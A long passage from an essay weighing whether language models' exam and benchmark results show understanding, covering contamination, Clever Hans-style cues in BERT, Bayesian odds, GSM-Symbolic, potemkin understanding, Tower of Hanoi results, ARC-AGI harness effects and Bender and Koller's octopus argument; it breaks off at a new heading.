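GPT-4's own results gave a reason to check whether its exam scores mean what a person's would. OpenAI also tested it on the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for pupils up to about sixteen, and it scored 30 out of 150. The contest has 25 multiple-choice questions with five options each and gives six points for a correct answer, so random guessing would earn 30 points on average. On the AMC 12, a harder contest for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60. A student with its SAT mathematics score of 700 would be unlikely to do no better than guessing on the easier contest, and even less likely to then score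 twice as high on the harder one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI systems will often combine abilities far beyond ours with errors that few people would make.

Exams also leave out things that their designers can take for granted in people. A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates will invent court cases, because people who have learned the law rarely do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law when taking the exam, but not in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says that a model that can pass medical exams does not necessarily give good medical advice, although he also cites evidence on the other side.

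The scores can still be useful, but researchers have to find out which other abilities a high score predicts in models, as the College Board did for students.

### Contamination

Published exams and their answers are widely available online in practice papers, textbooks and forums, so they are also in training data. Students use practice papers too, but no student can read all of them and remember a large part of what they read.

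In March 2023, the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Most of its training data came from before September 2021. If the old problems were no easier than the new ones, the most likely explanation is that its training data included the old ones or their solutions.

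OpenAI checked for contamination in the exams it reported by searching the training data for matching strings of characters. It scored GPT-4 with and without the questions it found, and published the lower of the two scores. That is a reasonable precaution, but the search would miss a question that someone had reworded on a forum.

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the *Nature* comment, that developers train models on artificial data closely resembling the benchmarks. They also cite medical studies in which models remained accurate when key information was missing from the question. These correct answers should worry us more than wrong ones, because the models probably got them from something other than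 the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

### Clever Hans and the word "not"

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, wasn't cheating, and Hans could also answer when other people asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then arranged trials in which the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten otherwise. Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the count reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when they straightened up.

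A language model can find cues in the wording of a test in much the same way. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT, a Google language model much smaller than current ones, on a benchmark called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, and the model has to choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

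BERT got up to 77 percent of the items right, close to the average of about 80 percent for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT was following the arguments, so they looked for cues in the wording that could explain its score. When only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", choosing that one was right 61 percent of the time. Other words also helped predict the answer. A version of BERT given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, could still get 71 percent right.

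They then added a second version of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, so the cues no longer helped. A person who can follow the argument would barely notice the change. Even after training on the new kind of item, BERT averaged 50 percent, the same as guessing, and its best run reached 53 percent.

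BERT's failure shows that a model can come within three points of human performance on a test of reasoning with little or no ability to reason, though it doesn't show that current models rely on the same cues. The problem wasn't visible in the original score. Niven and Kao found it as Pfungst had, by testing a case in which the trick and the real ability would produce different answers. Researchers have since tried similar alterations on newer models.

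### How much should a pass change our minds?

We can put numbers on this, though the ones below are invented. Suppose we start with even odds that a model understands the material on an exam. Suppose also that a model with understanding would pass with probability 0.9, and one without it with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply our initial odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

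new odds = old odds × P(pass given understanding) ÷ P(pass given no understanding) = 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1 that the model understands, or a probability of 90 percent. But suppose the questions have been online for years, so that a model without understanding would pass with probability 0.85. The ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, and our probability rises only from 50 percent to about 51 percent. The same result is then almost no evidence of understanding.

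Chen, Belkin and colleagues say that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. Twenty passes on exams of the second kind would raise the odds to about 3 to 1 if the passes were independent, but they usually aren't. If a model passed one exam because its training data included the questions, it probably passed many of the others for the same reason, and the twentieth pass then adds very little evidence beyond the first.

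Two people can also agree about an exam and still disagree widely about whether the model understands. Someone who puts the odds of understanding at 1 to 99 before the good exam should put them at 1 to 11 afterwards, a probability of about 8 percent. Bender could reasonably accept the result and remain a sceptic.

### The reasons critics give for a double standard

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the best reason I have seen, in a comment on the Daily Nous article. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If we knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough. In the terms of the calculation, a good result without the real thing is now more likely. We are applying the same standard in both situations. The example also suggests that we should look more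 closely at the fruit.

But Maudlin also thinks that good output alone could never be enough, because a sufficiently large look-up table could produce it without any intelligence. This is a fair objection to the view that intelligence simply *is* good output. It is weaker against an inference to the best explanation, because nobody could build the table, so it can't explain what a real model does. Maudlin replies that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

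Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the human mind is a black box, and that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. He says we do have another explanation for what language models do, because we know they work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens. He would accept that a machine is generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

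I don't think this requirement can be right. If neuroscientists one day explain everything we say in terms of neurons, we won't conclude that nobody ever understood anything. Yet Vannacci's view seems to imply that we can credit people with understanding only until neuroscientists find that explanation. He also seems to commit the redescription fallacy, because he treats the goal of training as a full explanation of what a model does.

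The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), arguing that the definition in the comment is so broad that a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. He compares AI to stage magic. However good Penn and Teller's tricks become, we know they are only simulating magic, because they use ordinary methods such as sleight of hand. He says we don't weigh evidence to reach that conclusion, and that the same goes for AI. In terms of the calculation, his initial odds are zero, so no exam result can change them.

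The comparison with magic is convincing only if ordinary methods cannot produce understanding. A chess program really wins its games and a calculator really adds, though both use ordinary methods. Feser argues that understanding is different because algorithms respond to the form of symbols and never to their meaning, a claim he takes from the philosopher John Searle. His case depends on that claim, which exam scores neither support nor undermine.

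Salvaggio objects that engineers designed language models for the "explicit task of deceiving functionalists", so judging them by the tests they were built to pass is circular. He is right that training a model to sound knowledgeable makes its fluency weaker evidence of knowledge. But much post-training now rewards answers that a program has checked, such as the solution to a hard integral, which a model can't get right just by sounding knowledgeable.

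Marcus and his co-authors also have some experimental evidence that people and models can reach the same answers differently. In a study that rated the reliability of news sources, models often matched human evaluators' ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident rating anyway. I find this more persuasive than the general arguments about mechanism. But the researchers found the difference by observing the models' behaviour in harder cases, so the finding is a reason to use better tests rather than give up on testing.

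The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* makes the simpler objection that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so models may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The same is true of understanding, as the tickle example showed, so a list of what a model can do matters more than an overall verdict.

### Unpublished questions and new mathematics

Defenders of the models can answer much of this by using questions that could not have been in the training data. If a model without understanding would be unlikely to pass such an exam, a pass is again strong evidence of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that models generalise beyond their training data, and warns against dismissing every success as memorisation. A sceptic who assumes, without checking, that the model has seen every correct answer before is making a claim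 that cannot be tested.

FrontierMath was meant to solve the problem by keeping most of its questions private. But in January 2025, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. I see no reason to think that this access explains Astra's score, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. Bender was complaining about this when she said that the data must not be hidden.

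Testing models on unsolved mathematics problems avoids this difficulty because there are no known answers to leak. By early 2026, models had solved several of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus and his co-authors were unimpressed, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results mainly reflect fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. They add that some Erdős problems remained open because few people had tried them.

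They may well be right about those problems, but this is an odd argument against understanding. If a student recognised that a known technique fits an unsolved problem and applied it correctly, we would normally say the student understood the technique. Most mathematicians spend their careers doing this. Tao's remark rules out only great originality, which the *Nature* comment reserves for its top tier and does not claim for the models.

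Some sceptics say that models can only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, and can never extrapolate beyond them. In the discussion of a comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one philosopher replied that the distinction breaks down for these systems, because a model represents a text with so many values that almost any new input lies outside the region the training examples span. Another participant thought that models do only interpolate, but that people do the same most of the time, even in science.

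In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had hardly any time to judge how original the work is.

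If a model proves a new theorem and the proof has been checked, we know the answer wasn't in its training data, but we would still want to know how many attempts it took. If the model proposes ten thousand proofs and a checker rejects all but one, the result is partly due to the checker. If the model usually succeeds within a few attempts, and can identify which step would fail if an assumption changed, its success is very hard to explain without functional understanding.

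Even then, the evidence would be about mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial functional understanding "in bounded domains", but not the experiential kind that people have. If a person proved a new theorem, we would readily infer that they could also follow a newspaper article or a joke. Whether we can infer this about a model is the same question of validity that the SAT raised.

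## What do failures on altered and unfamiliar questions show?

A pupil who can work out the cost of three tickets at £4 each should also be able to work out the cost of five melons at £2 each, because both problems have the same structure, a quantity times a price. If she gets only the tickets right, her teacher will suspect that she remembered the answer. Researchers test language models in the same way, by keeping the structure of a problem, changing other things, and seeing whether the model still succeeds. BERT failed such a test when researchers negated the claims in it.

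The check is fair only if someone who understands the original question would find the altered one no harder. Most arguments about the experiments below are over whether the altered questions met this condition, because a change that a person hardly notices can greatly affect a model that processes text as tokens.

### Oliver's kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, which they tried on 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also made a version with an added remark that is irrelevant to the answer. The first and last rows below paraphrase one of their items, and the middle row is an invented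 example of new names and numbers.

| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New names and numbers | Mia picks 31 plums on Monday, 40 on Tuesday, and twice Monday's number on Wednesday. How many does she have? | 133 |
| Irrelevant remark | The plain question, plus the information that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. | 190 |

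OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both worked out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions lowered accuracy the most by far. Accuracy dropped by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Changing the names and numbers had a smaller effect. Most models scored lower on these changed questions than on the originals, possibly because the originals were in their training data, but the difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

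Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied from set to set. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But luck alone can produce a gap that large, since a model with an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly would typically score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 such sets than on the worst.

They suspect that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning, and say that the results of a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change. They did not test any schoolchildren. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 French primary pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. Seventy-six used the numbers to work out an age. The usual explanation is that school had taught them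 to expect every number in a problem to matter.

Perhaps o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis for a similar reason. But Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignores an irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so this explanation is weaker for these two models than for the children.

These results are from 2024, and the 65 percent figure is not evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at mathematics. But given the uneven abilities that Mitchell describes, a high score on research problems doesn't settle whether a model would ignore the irrelevant detail about the small kiwis.

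### Defining a rhyme without being able to write one

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation and *F<sub>h</sub>* the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of examples such that anyone with an interpretation in *F<sub>h</sub>* who gets them all right must have *f\**.

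If a model's interpretation lies outside *F<sub>h</sub>*, the model can get the whole keystone right and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. It is the same question of validity as with the SAT, in a form that researchers can test.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Once a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

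The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing scored 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27.5 percent of these questions wrong, which is a lot for systems that had just given the right definition.

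Rhyme is an awkward example, since it depends on sound and the model reads tokens. But this can't explain the failures in game theory.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to grade their own work. In one exchange, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but rejected this answer when asked to grade it. Models averaged 0.62 on this test, where 1 again means no better than guessing. A simpler test of whether models recognise their own examples gave very different results. Gemini 2.0 had one of the best scores on the simpler test, 0.09, and the worst on the other, 0.86. If both tests measured a single lack of understanding, their results would probably agree more closely.

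The researchers did not give the questions to people. They use examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would fail in these ways, but teachers often meet students who can recite a definition without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and enlarged the keystone to include some correct uses of the concept, after which models scored only modestly better on their measure of understanding. However, that measure required ten further correct answers in a row, and someone who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time would have only about a 60 percent chance of doing that.

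The newest model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, dates from January 2025. It scored 0.03 on the simpler test and 0.66 on the other, so even its results don't clearly show how a 2026 model would perform.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Adding disks is another way to alter a problem while keeping its structure, because the rules stay the same.

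*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this and three similar puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at around eight. Each model had a puzzle size beyond which it solved almost nothing. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it.

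Within days, the researcher Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credits to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. He points out that one of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues counted these impossible cases as failures by the models. This is a serious error, but it affects only the larger versions of one puzzle.

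Lawsen's other objection is about the length of the answer. Each move takes roughly ten tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, which would have taken only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the limit can't be the cause, and suggests that the models cut the list short even though they had room to finish it. When he asked for a program that solves the puzzle for fifteen disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. However, he ran only a few trials, and many programming textbooks contain that program, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

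A sudden collapse could also result from occasional errors adding up over a long solution. Suppose a model uses the correct method but has a 1 percent chance of getting each move wrong. It would solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with five disks, 8 percent of the time with eight, and about once in 29,000 attempts with ten. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks without a mistake, and a mistake would not prove that they had failed to understand the puzzle.

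But occasional slips can't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it went wrong before the fiftieth move. In the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves, it got no further than the fourth. They suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle because they are scarcer online. Neither of Lawsen's objections applies to this case, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the model relied on familiarity with a puzzle.

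Models released in 2026 have since faced a harder version of this challenge, in which they must discover a puzzle's rules before planning any moves.

### ARC-AGI, where every question is new

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI, a test he had designed so that memory would be of little use. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly on the test for years, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

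ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. The best models' scores rose from about 3 percent in May 2025 to above 90 percent by July 2026, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests.

The ARC Prize Foundation itself is cautious about this improvement. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could raise a model's score without seeing the secret questions. The developer has a model invent similar puzzles, checks its solutions automatically, and trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, little in the secret ones is new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as plain digits, without any mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning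 it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had been trained on ARC material, though not that it had seen the secret tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

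A level's score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *h* is the number of moves in a typical successful human attempt and *a* is the model's number. A model that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25 percent on that level, and one that needs fewer moves than a person gets only a small bonus. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, so a completed level scores at least about 4 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

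Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50 percent, so it completed hardly any levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two later models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day in September, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

The difference between Astra's two scores is due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets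 long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. A chess player who forgot his thinking after every move and had only his own notes would also play worse than usual. The right figure for comparing Astra with other models is 62.7 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including the site's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness.

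The 99.9 percent figure is more informative about whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, provided that the harness didn't solve the game for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to a harness that is built for the test or contains knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

*ARC-AGI-3* shows why it matters whether a harness supplies a strategy or only retains the model's own reasoning, which adds no information about the game. Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0 to 97.1 percent with a harness that researchers had built with some of the public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy, and it worked only where it fit the game.

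### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and fellow philosopher Charles Rathkopf think that researchers often interpret a model's failures too simply. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they describe the mistake of holding models to human standards without justifying those standards and overlooking abilities that differ from ours. This is the opposite of the well-known mistake of seeing human qualities in a machine without good evidence.

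One form of it, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to treat every failure of performance as a lack of competence. A model may fail because of the way the question is put. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which sentence it gives the higher probability. Researchers often find more grammatical knowledge with the second method, because judging sentences on request is a separate skill.

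Another obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can go over a problem repeatedly before it answers. The task was to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars, and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The wrong answer after a few passes therefore showed only that the model had stopped too soon. A model may also have several mechanisms for a task that interfere with one another.

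A failure can be much weaker evidence against understanding when an obstacle would often make even a model that understands the problem fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails an altered version of a problem with probability 0.05 if it understands the problem and 0.6 if it doesn't. A failure then divides the odds that it understands by 12. If an obstacle raises the first probability to 0.5, a failure reduces those odds by only a sixth.

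It is often hard to say what counts as an obstacle. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on analogy puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins X, L, K, W, B, F, Z, T, and XLK becomes XLW, then BFZ should become BFT. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the list.

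A defender can always think of some obstacle to blame for a model's failure. That excuse is credible only if the model succeeds once someone removes the obstacle without giving away the answer. OpenAI did this test after GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence, because asking for a program removes the long list of moves but also lets the model answer from memory.

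Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model has no real competence if it matches human performance by a different method. They argue that if a network learns a way of adding that works for any numbers, it can add, even if no person has ever added that way. This argument would answer Marcus's point that similar outputs can come from different processes, but only where the model's process also works on unfamiliar cases.

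### Which people did the researchers test?

Critics and defenders both appeal to what a person would have done, so it matters whether anyone checked.

| Test | People who took it |
|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | None |
| Potemkin understanding | None |
| The Illusion of Thinking | None |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people, who scored 97 and 98 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | More than 400, with at least two solving each task |
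| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500, with ten attempting each game |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the first version and the rule that two people had to solve each task in the second. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, though for many games six or more did. A typical person would not finish them all. The human number of moves for a level is based only on the people who completed it, so it is a fairly demanding standard. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human number on 96 percent of levels.

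A comparison between people and models can also be unfair if they are prepared differently. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on long sentences with clauses inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

People also fail altered problems. In 1982, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox showed students four cards, each with a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. They asked which cards the students would turn over to check that everyone drinking beer was over 19. Of 40 students, 29 chose correctly, but none did on a version that had the same logic and used letters and numbers.

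This helps the defenders less than it may seem to. The students may have understood conditional rules and been put off by the letters, or they may have understood drinking laws but had no general grasp of conditional rules to apply elsewhere. Critics draw the second conclusion about the models, and they can consistently draw it about the students too.

### Do repairs only cover known gaps?

Critics respond to the rising scores by arguing that once researchers publish a weakness, developers can train models on similar problems until it disappears, but the next unfamiliar problem will expose another. LeCun makes a version of this argument against pure language models. *ARC-AGI-3* partly supports it, saying that reasoning models still depend on training in a particular field, though they now learn ways of reasoning about the field instead of the answers.

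The history of the ARC tests seems to support this. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1, but a few months later the best models scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Later models that did well on both then scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Strong results on one version still don't guarantee strong results on the next. On the leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, has 89 percent on the first version, 61.3 percent on the second and 2.8 percent on the third.

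But the foundation designs every version to be easy for people and hard for AI. Current models will always score low at first on a test built around their weaknesses, whatever they understand. If someone chose a student's exam questions from the topics she had failed before, we would learn little from her marks about how well she knew the whole subject.

Astra's result is a problem for the strongest form of the argument. It played private games that the foundation had designed to differ from the public ones, wrote down compact rules for how objects moved and what each control did, and used those rules to plan. OpenAI may have trained it on many games of the same general kind, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out. Even so, a fix that lets a model work out new games in fewer moves than most players who succeeded does far more than fill known gaps. Within games like these,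 the model's skill is hard to distinguish from the ability the critics said was missing.

They can still argue that such games are a narrow field. ARC Prize agrees that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

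## Can a system trained on text learn what words mean?

When Astra plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, it presses a key and gets back a changed grid. In pretraining, the model takes no such actions and receives only text, so it encounters the word "coconut" among other words but never encounters a coconut. In 2020, Emily Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, argued that a model trained this way cannot learn what words mean, no matter how much text it receives. Much of the later debate about meaning in language models consists of replies to them.

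### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning links form to something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate. If *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation between them:

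*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*M* contains a pair (*e*, *i*) whenever someone can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. If you say "It's cold in here" and I close the window, I have inferred your intent, although you never mentioned a window. Sentences also have a meaning that stays the same each time they are used, but Bender and Koller think this too must connect with the world, for example by determining what would make the sentence true.

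Bender and Koller argue that training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so a model can't learn from it which intents go with which expressions, no matter how much text it is given. They compare this with training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without ever showing it what a program does, and then asking it to run one. They agree that the test would be ridiculous, and say this is their point, because someone who knows what Java means can run Java programs.

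Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. This definition covers a base model, but not a chatbot after post-training.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing on some but not all mainstream definitions of meaning. Critics can resist it by rejecting its definition of meaning or by denying that text gives a model only form.

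### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is excellent at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the things A and B write about, so it could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

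Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that O will be no help, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and bears. If A survived, she would then notice the deception.

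The story contains a claim, that O doesn't know what the words mean, and a prediction, that O's behaviour will eventually reveal this. Searle's older Chinese Room thought experiment includes no such prediction, since it assumes perfect answers from the start. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail any sufficiently sensitive test, and we can check whether it does.

Bender and Koller tried the test on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When they typed in A's plea for help with the bear, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the plea into a story about a survivalist, who in one version advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would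 argue, beyond any pure language model.

Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic. Guerzhoy (*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, 2024) points out that researchers have since taught small networks of the same general design to add whole numbers. Nobody seems to have repeated the bear test systematically, but current chatbots typically respond to such a plea with ordinary safety advice, such as backing away slowly and holding up the sticks to look bigger.

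Good advice about bears is weak evidence that a chatbot knows what a bear is, because the internet is full of such advice, while O had only overheard two people chatting. These chatbots have also had post-training. But Bender and Koller said that the amount of text makes no difference, and they presented the bear and the sum as problems that a system trained on form would fail. They could now say that a model can give useful answers without grasping any meaning. That position is consistent, but it abandons their prediction and makes their argument depend entirely on how they define meaning.

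Bender and Koller also thought that O, their hypothetical octopus, would have to memorise infinitely many replies to impersonate a person forever, but a model that has learned to add can answer sums it has never seen.

Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" makes the same claim about meaning, that the model combines forms without reference to what they mean. People often take the phrase to mean that models only repeat what they have read. A single original proof would refute that weaker claim, but a new combination of forms is no evidence against the claim about meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) challenges the stronger claim with tasks that resemble invented languages.

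### Harnad's dictionary

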